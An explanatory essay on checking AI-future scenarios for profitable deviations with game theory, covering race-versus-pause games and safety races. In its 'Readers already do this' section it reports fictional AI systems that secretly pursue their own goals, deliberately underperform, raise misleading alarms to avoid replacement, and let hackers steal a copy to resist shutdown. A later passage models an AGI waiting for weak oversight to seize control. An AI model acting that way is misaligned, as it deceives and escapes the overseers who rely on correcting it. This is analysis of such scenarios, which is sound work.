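# Checking AI Scenarios for Profitable Deviations with Game Theory

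## What it means to check a story for profitable deviations

Game theory studies situations, such as chess, wage bargaining and arms races, in which the result of one actor's choice depends on what other actors choose. It can also be used to judge stories about the future. Many forecasts about artificial intelligence are narrative scenarios that describe, often month by month, what governments, companies and AI systems do and how it all ends. At every step, the writer implies that the actor had no better option. Checking a scenario for profitable deviations means writing down these implied claims and looking for counterexamples. A profitable deviation is a change of strategy by one actor, while the others keep theirs, that leaves that actor better off by its own payoffs. A payoff is a number or rank that expresses how much an actor wants an outcome.

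In an invented example, the "pause story", two rival states, A and B, agree to pause the building of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in almost every field, and the pause holds for years. A reader sees only that both states pause. The reader isn't told whether B could have run a secret project, what B would have gained from it, whether A would have found out, or what A would have done then. Without this information, a reader can't tell whether the peaceful ending follows from what the two states want or whether the writer simply imposed it.

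### From a path to a game

*Charting the Shapes of Stories with Game Theory* (Daskalakis, Gemp and colleagues, 2024) treats a story as one path through a tree. The tree starts at the beginning of the story and forks at every decision, with a branch for each option, until each path ends in an outcome. It also forks at chance events, such as whether a letter arrives in time. The game is the whole tree, with payoffs for every actor at every outcome, including outcomes the writer never thought about.

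The tree also has to show what each actor knows when it chooses. If B cannot tell whether A is honestly pausing or secretly racing, those two positions form one *information set* for B, and B must choose the same action in both.

A strategy is a plan for what an actor would do at every point where it might have to choose, including points the story never reaches. Suppose B moves first, either keeping the pause or cheating, and A sees this and then either keeps pausing or resumes building. Because A's plan must cover both of B's possible moves, A has four strategies: pause whatever B does, resume whatever B does, copy B, or do the opposite of B. The story shows only A's response to the move B actually makes, which is half of A's plan.

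When actors choose without seeing each other's choices, a payoff table can replace the tree. The rows are one actor's strategies, the columns are the other's, and each cell holds both payoffs. For many purposes, only the order of each actor's payoffs matters. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* warns that payoffs can't be compared between actors, so a 3 for A is not "more" than a 2 for B. The distances between one actor's own payoffs start to matter when chance or uncertainty is involved, because the actor then has to compare average payoffs.

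A *best response* is the strategy that gives an actor the most against a particular choice by the others. A *dominant strategy* does better than the actor's alternatives whatever the others choose, so an actor that has one needs to know only its own payoffs. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per actor, in which each is a best response to the rest, so no single actor has a profitable deviation. To reach one, each actor must also be right about what the others will do. Some games have no equilibrium in fixed choices. For example, if one player wins when two coins match and the other wins when they differ, the loser always wants to switch. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may randomise.

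Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, gives the basic argument for why forecasters should care about equilibrium. If all the actors in a game believed a prediction that was not a Nash equilibrium, at least one of them would prefer to do something other than what it predicted for them, so believing the prediction would make it false. This is a fairly practical worry for AI scenarios, since officials and company staff can read them.

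### Three small games

The prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken are common in writing about conflict between states. In each game, two actors either cooperate or defect, and the games differ in how an actor ranks the four possible results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) uses the usual letters for these results: R (the reward when both cooperate), T (the temptation, for a lone defector), S (the sucker's payoff, for a lone cooperator) and P (the punishment when both defect). In the pause story, cooperating means pausing and defecting means racing to build. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

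In the **prisoner's dilemma** the order is T > R > P > S.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by racing and 2 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. Racing is dominant for A, and by symmetry for B, so both race and get 1 each, although both would have gotten 2 by pausing.

In the **stag hunt**, R is above both T and P, and both of those are above S. The name comes from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can leave to catch a hare alone. These are Myerson's numbers:

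| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 50, 50 | 0, 40 |
| A races | 40, 0 | 20, 20 |

Now A's best response is to pause if B pauses and to race if B races. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria, and both states prefer mutual pausing. If A puts the chance that B pauses at *p*, pausing brings 50*p* on average and racing brings 40*p* + 20(1 − *p*), and the two are equal at *p* = 2/3. A state that thinks its rival is 60 per cent likely to pause would therefore race, even though both would prefer to pause together.

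In **chicken** the order is T > R > S > P. Two drivers drive toward each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but a crash is the worst result for both.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Here each state's best response is to do the opposite of what the other does, so if neither randomizes, the equilibria are the two cells in which one state races and the other gives way.

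So the same story, in which both sides pause, fails under the rankings of the prisoner's dilemma, passes under those of the stag hunt, and fails under those of chicken for a different reason (each state would race because it expects the other to hold back). The result depends almost entirely on the ranking. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985) puts payoff structure first among three sets of conditions that explain when states without a common authority cooperate. But Wagner argues in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of the international conflict that people use them to explain. It seems right to use these small games to describe rankings, and to expect most scenarios to need a game tree.

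### The procedure

In outline the check goes like this.

1. List the actors, including any that the writer treats as scenery. An AI system belongs on the list if the plot depends on what it chooses.
2. Write out a strategy for each actor: what it does in the story, and what it would do at the points the story never reaches.
3. Pick one actor, hold the others' strategies fixed, and look for a strategy that would leave this actor better off by its own payoffs.
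4. Restore that actor's original strategy and do the same for the next one.
5. Repeat all this from every decision point in the tree, on the path or off it.

The procedure changes one actor's strategy at a time, so it will miss cases where two actors could gain by switching together. The last step makes the standard stricter than Nash equilibrium because it rules out empty threats, which an actor would not want to carry out when the time came.

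Most of the work is in step 2, as the pause story shows. The check on B uses its payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma, which are 2 if the pause holds, 3 if B cheats and A keeps pausing, and 1 if B cheats and A resumes. If A's strategy is to pause whatever B does, B has a profitable deviation, because cheating gives it 3 instead of 2. If A will pause only while B pauses and resume if B cheats, cheating gives B only 1, so B stays in. The events in the story are the same under both strategies, but only the second version passes the check on B. (Racing was dominant in the table because neither state could react to the other, whereas the tree lets A react.) The check on A has to cover whether it could gain by leaving the pause first and whether it would really want to resume after catching B.

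In nearly all peaceful stories, the reason nothing happens lies in a branch that nobody took. *Analytic Narratives and Case Studies*, by Levi and Weingast, gives the example of a country that maintains a large and expensive army and is not attacked by its opponent. The army may deter the opponent, or the opponent may never have had any interest in attacking, in which case the army is a waste of money. Both explanations fit the events equally well, but they differ in what the opponent believes would follow an attack. The paper also cites the historian Niall Ferguson's point that to understand why Britain entered the First World War, one has to know what the British believed would happen if they stayed out. For a scenario writer, B's reason for keeping the pause affects what should happen in later chapters. If A loses the means to respond, the pause ought to end if B kept it out of fear of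 that response, but not if B simply does not want superintelligence.

### Where the practice comes from

The prisoner's dilemma dates from early 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians recruited by the RAND Corporation to think about military strategy, had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times. Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners for an audience of psychologists. The economist Thomas Schelling applied this kind of reasoning to threats, promises and deterrence in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He relied on examples more than theorems and, as Myerson recounts, was sceptical about how much practical use game theory had been up to then. His examples depended on who moves first and who knows what, which a payoff table tends to hide, and Myerson credits him with pushing theorists towards the tools that now handle such questions. According to the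 Belfer Center's *Schelling helped stop Cold War turning very hot*, he took the absence of trust for granted and assumed only that rivals were broadly rational, not that they wanted peace. Historians and political scientists later applied the same tools to past events under the name "analytic narratives", after a 1998 book by Robert Bates, Levi, Weingast and others. Mongin (2018), in *Analytic Narratives*, describes the genre as a combination of the historian's narrative with formal theories of rational choice, above all games in tree form. More recently, *Framing an Analytic Narrative* (2025) applies one general model to the confrontations between states over Bosnia in 1908–1909, in July 1914, and over the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. Testing an AI scenario applies the method to events that have not happened, so there is no archive to consult about what the actors believed.

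### Readers already do this

*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, features a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI system Agent-4 secretly pursues its own goals. In one of the two endings, Agent-4 takes about a month to design a successor, Agent-5, that serves those goals. A reader, Gatlen, objected that Agent-4 should stall if it can't be sure Agent-5 would share its goals, because a more capable successor would make it obsolete. It could deliberately do slightly worse work and raise alarms about Agent-5's safety until competition from a Chinese rival forced it to proceed. Gatlen's intuitive estimate, not based on a model, was a 21.3 per cent chance that Agent-4 would even believe it had solved the problem of passing on its goals in a month.

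This objection is a search for a profitable deviation, though Gatlen does not call it that. Gatlen picks one actor, proposes a different strategy for it, and argues that the gain outweighs the risk of discovery. But the objection does not specify the other actors' strategies, as a game would require. Stalling is profitable only if OpenBrain is slow to notice and the Chinese rival is far enough behind, and Gatlen does not say how either would respond.

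The scenario's publisher, the AI Futures Project, has done something similar. In the other ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain discovers the problem and shuts Agent-4 down. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) considers that Agent-4 might not "go down without a fight", and reruns the events with Agent-4 making a different choice. Agent-4, which works on OpenBrain's security, now lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and so gains an ally abroad. The new version also gives OpenBrain two close American competitors and changes some smaller assumptions, so Agent-4's decision alone cannot explain why the plot is so different.

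### Consistent, unique or likely

People who argue about a scenario often confuse three questions: whether the story is consistent with its actors' incentives, whether it is the only story that is, and whether it is likely. The procedure above answers only the first, and only for a particular game.

With help from a language model, Daskalakis and colleagues built two game trees for the end of *Romeo and Juliet*. In the simpler tree, the equilibrium has Juliet faking her death and Romeo choosing to live, although he does not know her plan, so Shakespeare's ending fails the check. The larger tree adds a chance that grief overwhelms Juliet and she really kills herself. Romeo, who cannot tell a real death from a faked one, now has reason to despair, and the ending passes. A writer can probably make many stories pass by adding a branch like this, so a pass means little unless there is independent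 evidence for the branch.

Even in the larger tree, the play is not the only consistent story. Juliet's equilibrium strategy is to choose between faking her death and marrying Paris with equal probability, so a version in which she marries Paris fits her incentives equally well. The stag hunt shows this more starkly, because a pause that holds and a race that nobody wanted are both equilibria of the same payoff table. Choosing between them requires something outside the payoffs that leads everyone to expect the same result, which Schelling called a focal point. A past agreement that both states remember might serve as one.

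A rationalised story can still be unlikely, because Daskalakis and colleagues require only that its path have positive probability in equilibrium. Their language model estimated an 80 to 90 per cent chance that grief overwhelms Juliet and a 30 per cent chance that her message reaches Romeo in time. For the path Shakespeare wrote, Juliet must withstand the grief, the coin toss must select the potion and the message must fail. With those guesses, and 85 per cent for grief, that path has a probability of about 5 per cent (0.15 × 0.5 × 0.7).

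A story that fails the check can still happen, because real actors do not always play their equilibrium strategies. Flood and Dresher's two colleagues played a fixed number of rounds, so the equilibrium was for both to defect every time, but they did not follow it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nash wrote to the experimenters that nobody could be expected to reason backwards through a hundred moves.

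## Turning a story into players, options and payoffs

To check a scenario for profitable deviations, an analyst first has to turn the prose into a game. That means deciding who the players are, what they could have done, what they knew, where the game ends and how much each player wants each ending. These decisions can determine the result before anyone looks for a deviation, so it helps to make them one at a time and write them down.

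The pause story needs more detail before anyone can code it. Suppose the agreement is a treaty under which each state admits the other's inspectors to its large data centres. The narrator says each state complies because the other would sabotage a cheater.

### Who counts as a player

An actor should be a separate player if its choices can change the ending and its payoffs differ from those of whoever it answers to. If the plot would stay the same when the actor did what its superior wanted, the coder can treat the two as one player. In the pause story, honest inspectors are part of the state that sends them, but an inspector whom B could bribe would be a separate player.

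Coders usually start with states as the players. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a moratorium on superintelligence as a game between two states because, they argue, very few countries have the necessary computing infrastructure and talent. They concede that each state also contains many smaller games. In the United States, for example, the governing party is trying to win the next election, which can favour policies that hurt the country in the long run. Hudson (2005) argues in *Foreign Policy Analysis* that everything in international relations comes down to human decision makers, alone or in groups, and that a single rational actor called "the state" is a bad approximation of them.

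Splitting a state into several players is useful when conflicting interests inside it would change the plot. If B's leaders want the pause, but its security service would gain from a secret project and could hide one from them, the treaty can fail because the security service has a profitable deviation, even though B, treated as a single player, has none. The same goes for a company that owns the data centres and would profit from building.

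An AI system can enter the game as a player or as a chance event. Many models treat loss of control as a chance event with a fixed probability. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) instead has two players, an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system about as capable as people across all kinds of tasks) and the human authorities. The AGI either stays peaceful or tries to seize control, and the humans either trust it or shut it down first. The choice of model matters because if an AI system waits for a moment of weak oversight, the risk depends on what the humans do, and a fixed probability leaves that out. Nobody builds a superintelligence in the pause story, so a chance event is probably good enough for working out whether a player would gain by building one. If the story continued with A building one, the system would need to be a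 player.

Every extra player makes the game much larger. A game between two players with two options each has four cells and eight payoffs. Adding a company and an AI system to each side, also with two options each, brings it to six players, 64 cells and 384 payoffs, and nobody has evidence for that many numbers. This is a decent reason to include few players, as long as the coder says who was left out.

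### Options, timing and knowledge

Characters consider only the options that the plot requires, so the coder has to list everything each player could do at each point, including things no character thinks of. The safeguards in a story are a good place to start, since somebody must have feared whatever they guard against. Inspections suggest that a state could build in secret. If A threatens to sabotage B's project, A must be able to do it, and could do it even if B has kept the treaty.

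Other options have to come from outside the text. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes what a state might do if it were falling behind: steal the leader's model, train its own system on the leader's outputs, sabotage the leader's project or fire missiles at its data centres. Adding just one such option can change the result. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China with sabotage among their options. The equilibrium is mutual sabotage, although mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth.

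An analyst can safely delete an option if it is physically impossible, or if another option gives that player a better payoff whatever the other players do. "B's president would never do that" is a claim about what the president wants, so it isn't a good reason to delete an option. It belongs in the payoffs, where a reader can dispute it.

Next comes the order of moves. Two moves count as simultaneous if neither player sees the other's move before making its own, even if months separate them. One reasonable coding of the pause story, after the treaty is signed, goes like this:

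1. Each state complies or builds in secret, without seeing the other's choice.
2. Inspectors visit. If a state is building, chance determines whether they find the project.
3. Each state reads its inspectors' report and decides whether to sabotage the other.
4. The game ends, either with a superintelligence or without one.

After a clean report, A cannot tell whether B complied or hid its project well, so both positions belong to one information set. Suppose A first thought B was 20 per cent likely to cheat, and that inspectors find half of all secret projects. A clean report then lowers A's estimate to about 11 per cent (0.1 divided by 0.9). The narrator's explanation, that A would sabotage a cheater, covers only cheaters the inspectors catch. It doesn't cover what A does when left with an 11 per cent suspicion, which happens every year of the story.

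### Where the game ends

Wherever the writer ends the story, the coder has to put a payoff at the end of every path to stand for everything that would happen afterwards. The pause story ends with the treaty still in force. Superintelligence might later be built safely, or the treaty might collapse the following year, and these outcomes are worth very different amounts to the two states.

Race models often end when someone builds the first superintelligence. The model by Roussel and colleagues does too, but they point out that in reality the loser might go on to build its own, which would change both the incentives and the risk of catastrophe.

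### Rankings and numbers

Each player's payoffs begin as a ranking of the endings. In the pause story, A might plausibly rank a safe win for itself first, then a world in which nobody builds superintelligence, then a safe win for B, and loss of control last. But a state that builds superintelligence risks loss of control for a chance at a safe win, and we can't tell from a ranking alone whether that gamble is worth taking.

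Suppose A's payoff is 10 for a safe win, 0 if nobody builds and −10 if B wins safely, and the risk of loss of control is 20 per cent. If loss of control is worth −11 to A, building while B pauses has an average payoff of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 11 = 5.8, which is more than 0, so A should build. If it is worth −90, the average is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90 = −10, so A should pause. The risk and A's ranking of the outcomes are the same in both cases, which differ only in how much worse loss of control is for A than a safe win by B.

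In the standard theory of utility, developed by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, these numbers describe which gambles a player would accept. If a safe win is still worth 10 to A and nobody building is worth 0, we can find *D*, the payoff from loss of control, by asking what risk of it would leave A undecided between building and leaving things as they are. If the answer is 10 per cent, then 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × *D* = 0, so *D* is −90. This means that A would accept a 9 per cent risk of losing control for an otherwise certain victory but refuse an 11 per cent risk. It does not measure deaths or damage. Multiplying all of A's payoffs by a hundred would not change which gambles A accepts.

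### The build-or-pause game

The usual argument against a pause is that the race to superintelligence is a prisoner's dilemma. Papenhausen, a doctoral student in philosophy, uses a game small enough to derive in full to dispute this in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong.

Two sides each choose to build or to pause. If nobody builds, nothing happens and both get 0. A side that builds first and keeps control of its AI gets *W*, and the other side, now dominated, gets *L*. Papenhausen sets *L* = −*W*, because whatever the winner gains it takes from the loser. With probability *q* the winner loses control, and then both sides get *D*, which is negative. If both build, each is equally likely to be first. The average payoffs to A are:

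| What the two sides do | Average payoff to A |
|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 |
| A builds, B pauses | (1 − *q*)*W* + *qD* |
| Both build | *qD* |
| A pauses, B builds | −(1 − *q*)*W* + *qD* |

If both players build and control holds, A is equally likely to win or lose, so *W* and −*W* cancel and only the risk remains.

Against a pausing rival, building pays if (1 − *q*)*W* + *qD* is above 0. Writing |*D*| for the size of the loss, this means (1 − *q*)*W* > *q*|*D*|. Moving the terms with *q* to one side gives *W* > *q*(*W* + |*D*|), and so

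*q* < *W* / (*W* + |*D*|).

If the rival builds, building beats pausing by (1 − *q*)*W*, which is positive unless loss of control is certain. Both sides prefer a joint pause to a joint race by *q*|*D*|, which is positive whenever there is any risk of losing control. So the two sides face a prisoner's dilemma below the threshold and a stag hunt above it.

With *W* = 10 and *D* = −90 the threshold is 10/100, or 10 per cent. Suppose that both states in the pause story put the risk of losing control at 5 per cent. Leaving inspections and sabotage aside for the moment, the payoffs are:

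| Risk of 5% | B pauses | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| A builds | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A gets 5 instead of 0 by building against a pausing B, and −4.5 instead of −14 by building against a building B. If both put the risk at 20 per cent, the payoffs become:

| Risk of 20% | B pauses | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
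| A builds | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

Now a state that breaks the pause alone loses 10, and mutual pausing is an equilibrium. Mutual building is still one as well.

The narrator said that fear of sabotage keeps both states in the treaty. At a risk of 5 per cent, the treaty does need some such deterrent, because without one each state expects to gain 5 by cheating. The story then depends on whether A would really carry out the sabotage, which needs a separate test. At 20 per cent, the narrator has given the wrong reason. Neither state wants to build while the other pauses, so the pause would survive even if both lost the means of sabotage. Inspections would still be useful, since each state needs to know that the other is pausing. Papenhausen makes the same point about treaties in general, arguing that in a stag hunt an agreement strictly speaking needs no enforcement, and that the hard part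 is verification and assurance. He claims only that such an agreement is feasible in the game-theoretic sense, leaving aside politics and personalities.

He is responding to Hunter Ash, who wrote on social media that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%", because a state that falls behind cannot retaliate. In the formula, a threshold of 50 per cent requires |*D*| = *W*, so loss of control would have to be no worse than defeat by the rival. If loss of control is 99 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 1 per cent. *L* does not appear in the formula, so however bad losing the race would be, it cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

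That seems right as far as it goes, but Ash's worry still applies to how confident a state must be that its rival will pause before it pauses itself. With a 20 per cent risk and the payoffs above, A does better by pausing if it thinks B is more than 44 per cent likely to pause. If defeat is five times as bad, so that *L* is −50, A needs to be about 71 per cent sure. The threshold for *q* is still 10 per cent, but a pause is much harder to reach between states that fear defeat this much.

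The two tables also depend on where Papenhausen ends the game. He assumes that the first superintelligence can defeat or prevent any later one, so only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. The game changes if both sides' systems are completed when both build, each escapes control independently with probability *q*, and one escape is enough to ruin everyone. At *q* = 20 per cent, the chance of catastrophe in a joint race rises from 20 to 36 per cent, and the payoff from joint building falls from −18 to −32.4, while the payoff from pausing alone stays at −26. A would then rather pause even if B builds, and the stag hunt becomes what game theorists call Harmony, where mutual pausing is the only equilibrium. Papenhausen acknowledged this possibility when a reader raised a similar game in the comments.

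The payoff of 0 for a joint pause is also an assumption about the ending. If a pause is worth *r* to each state, building while the rival pauses is better than pausing only when *q* is below (*W* − *r*)/(*W* + |*D*|). A pause that gives researchers time to make AI safe might be worth 5, which lowers the threshold from 10 to 5 per cent. A pause that delays each state's medical progress and economic growth by years might be worth −5, which raises it to 15 per cent. Building also costs money, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) subtracts an investment cost from the leader's payoff. A cost of 1 would lower the 10 per cent threshold to 9 per cent.

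### How much does the winner gain?

People argue about *W* more than any other number except the risk itself. Those who favour racing usually assume that the first state to build superintelligence, or even AGI, gets a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt this, partly because a lead of one step may be too small to dominate anyone. The leader might need to be at something like level 30 while its rivals are at level 15. Drawing on earlier work by Ding and Dafoe, they add that military strength depends largely on large numbers of weapons, and slow progress in robotics may limit how fast AI can produce them.

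Staying far ahead may also be hard. Pushing the frontier may take more resources than catching up, and a rival can copy a leader by training on its model's outputs or by stealing the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies are generally thought to reach level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where level 5 means withstanding the most serious operations of well-resourced states. A state that expects a rival to dominate it also has a strong reason to attack the rival's project before that happens.

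They do not regard any of this as conclusive. AI could help companies improve their security, and more efficient algorithms could let a leader pull away. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems quickly build better AI systems, could open a very large gap, but they reply that such rapid progress would also make loss of control more likely. In the build-or-pause game, that means a higher *q* and an unchanged *W*.

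Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show the effect of their arguments by revising a payoff table step by step. Each row gives one state's payoffs:

| Stage of the argument | Neither races | Races alone | Both race | Holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After adding the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
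| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first two rows are prisoner's dilemmas and the last is a stag hunt. In the third row, a state neither gains nor loses by leaving a joint pause, so the pause is a weak equilibrium. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe racing as no longer dominant there, but it still never does worse than holding back, and it does better if the other side races.

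They ask readers not to put much weight on the numbers beyond their order, but the order depends on how far each number moves. The case against a decisive advantage is a reason to lower the payoff from racing alone, and they lower it "modestly", from 4 to 3. Had they lowered it to 3.5, the third row would still be a prisoner's dilemma. The build-or-pause game shows roughly how large a cut is needed. At a risk of 5 per cent and with *D* at −90, building against a pausing rival stops being profitable when *W* falls below about 4.7, less than half of the original 10. A reader who thinks the winner gets a commercial lead for a few years may well accept a cut of that size, but one who expects lasting military supremacy will not, and the arguments about theft and robotics aren't enough to tell which reader is nearer the truth.

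A smaller prize does not always favour a pause, either. If the winner can't dominate the loser, the loser suffers less and may share in the benefits. Take *W* = 6, *L* = 0 and a risk of 2 per cent. Building alone is now worth about 4.1, building together 1.1, pausing together 0 and pausing alone −1.8. Both states would rather race together than pause together, so they would gain nothing from a treaty to pause. This order of payoffs is called Deadlock, and Papenhausen notes that it can appear at low risk when losing is less bad than winning is good. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has the same order of payoffs for a single round, before adding the risk that builds up over the race.

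The gain also depends on who receives it. A commenter on Papenhausen's post pointed out that for an individual leader, reaching superintelligence quickly could mean the difference between dying of old age and living almost indefinitely. Papenhausen doubted that government decision makers think about this, but allowed that heads of AI companies might. If the commenter is right, *W* is larger for the people who decide than for the state they represent, and modeling them as a single player hides that difference.

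Other critics of racing think the gain is even smaller. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the race with China is not worth running, and Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish actor. If they are right, people who call the situation a race have assumed the payoffs that would make it one.

### Payoffs chosen to fit the ending

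A coder can make any story stable by choosing the right payoffs. If every player gets 1 at the story's ending and 0 at every other ending, no player can gain by deviating. Hardly anyone would do this openly, but a coder can reach the same result in small steps. The coder assumes that the pause holds, infers that B must dread loss of control, sets *D* at about −90, and concludes that the pause is an equilibrium. That conclusion only restates the assumption that the pause holds. People who expect a race can make the same circular argument. They assume that states are racing, infer that states must value supremacy above safety, and conclude that the game is a prisoner's dilemma in which nobody can stop.

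The first protection is to set the payoffs before solving the game. Wikisum's *Frieden*, a student summary of a 1999 chapter on preferences in international relations, distinguishes strategies from preferences, which come first and rest on the benefits and drawbacks of outcomes. Before looking for any deviation, a coder can write down how each player ranks the endings, with a reason for each place. A ranking from somebody who has not read how the story ends would be better still. If the result then looks absurd, the coder may change a payoff, but only for a reason that would have been just as good before the result was known.

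Those reasons have to come from outside the plot. According to Duck of Minerva's *actor autonomy in choice theoretic accounts* (2013), political scientists usually prefer not to infer preferences from behaviour, and find it much easier to specify them in advance if they derive them from something like the actor's position in a larger structure. Moravcsik, in *Taking Preferences Seriously*, looks at the ideas, interests and institutions within a country that shape what its government wants. For B in the pause story, this suggests asking which groups would profit from a superintelligence, which would bear the risk, and which of them the government listens to. B's past conduct can also be evidence, as long as it comes from other situations, such as an earlier arms treaty, so that the pause story does not already assume it.

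The evidence on the risk of losing control doesn't settle much. Roussel and colleagues give racing a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, which is their own judgement from a range of expert survey results. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 per cent, but researchers give higher odds for a wider class of disasters, including permanent loss of control. In the surveys they cite, between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes that bad. With *W* = 10 and *D* = −90, the game is a prisoner's dilemma at 5 per cent and a stag hunt at 15 per cent, and a coder could cite the same literature for either figure. The game also needs the beliefs of governments, which may have little to do with those of researchers, and A and B may not share the same belief.

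Outside evidence can also be selective. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear loss of control, and one of their examples is President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which required developers to share safety test results. Arbel and Tokson begin by noting that President Trump rescinded that order as one of his first acts and that his administration later published an AI plan titled "Winning the Race". A coder who cites the order as evidence of what the American government wants has to mention that it was rescinded.

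Given how little anyone knows about *q* and *D*, it is usually better to report a threshold than a verdict. For the build-or-pause game the thresholds are easy to list:

| Size of the loss from *D*, as a multiple of *W* | Risk above which building alone does not pay |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 19 | 5% |
| 99 | 1% |

Readers who disagree about the risk can each find the row for their own estimate and see how bad loss of control must be for a joint pause to be an equilibrium. At the 15 per cent risk given by Roussel and colleagues, it must be at least 5.7 times as bad as winning is good. Roussel and colleagues present their own results in this form. They calculate how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence must be before the leading state would pause, and before the trailing state would pause if its rival paused or if its rival raced. They plot these thresholds against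 the size of the lead, so a reader who disagrees with them about the lead or the harm can still use the chart.

But a threshold is only reliable if the game is set up well. The 10 per cent figure assumes two players, two options, a pause worth nothing and a race that ends with the first superintelligence. A coder could choose any of these assumptions to suit the story's ending as easily as they could choose a payoff, so the assumptions also need reasons from outside the plot.

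## Testing simultaneous choices: race or hold back

Actors in a scenario often have to choose without seeing what their rivals choose. The check is then fairly short, because each strategy is a single choice and there are no later decision points at which a threat could turn out to be empty. The scenario passes if every actor's choice is a best response to the others' choices.

In the build-or-pause game, each side had two options. Many scenarios instead depend on a matter of degree, such as how much testing a company skips to finish first. In these scenarios, it is easiest to start with small changes. If being slightly less careful would make an actor better off, the scenario has a profitable deviation. Larger changes still need checking even if no small change would benefit the actor.

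### How careful to be

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early model of this kind, which later papers extend. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum *µ*, with all values equally likely. Each then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

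The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins and the rival's AI works, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, so cutting corners matters a great deal if capabilities only go up to 1 and much less if they go up to 10.

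For two companies with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each company's average payoff is its chance of winning multiplied by its level of safety.

Suppose that neither company knows its own capability or its rival's. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to the real situation, since AI developers know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. If both companies take full precautions, each gets 0.5. If one then lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5 per cent and its payoff to about 0.54, so a scenario in which both take full precautions fails the check. If both choose 0.5, each gets 0.25. A company that moved alone to 0.4 would get 0.238, and at 0.6 it would get 0.243, so neither change raises its payoff. This is the equilibrium, and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent.

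The general formula comes from the same comparison. Cutting safety by a small amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster, which hurts the team only if it would have won anyway, and that has probability 1/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *µ*/(*en*), capped at 1 (full safety).

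**Each team knows its own capability.** A team with capability *x* now chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1. With two companies and *e* = 1, that is half its capability. To check this for a company with capability 0.8, suppose its rival follows the rule. The rival's score is then half its capability, so it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.5. Our company has a score of 0.8 − *s* and wins with probability 2(0.8 − *s*), so its average payoff is 2*s*(0.8 − *s*). This is largest at *s* = 0.4, the value the rule gives. Weak companies take the largest risks, and the overall risk of disaster is 67 per cent.

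**Everyone knows every capability.** Suppose the companies have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 and both start with full precautions. The leader is certain to win and the follower gets 0. But if the follower lowers its safety to 0.85, it overtakes the leader and gets 0.85. The leader can win again by lowering its safety to just below 0.95, the follower can undercut it again, and so on. This ends when the follower has given up all its precautions and the leader's safety is 0.1, the size of its lead. The follower can then no longer win, and the leader would lose if it were any more careful. The risk of disaster is 90 per cent for this pair and averages 67 per cent over all pairs.

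With less enmity, the undercutting stops earlier. If the leader has safety *s* and an advantage of Δ, the follower has to go below *s* − Δ to overtake it, and gets (1 − *e*)*s* if it lets the leader win. Overtaking stops being worthwhile when *s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, or equivalently *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or full safety if Δ is larger than *e*.

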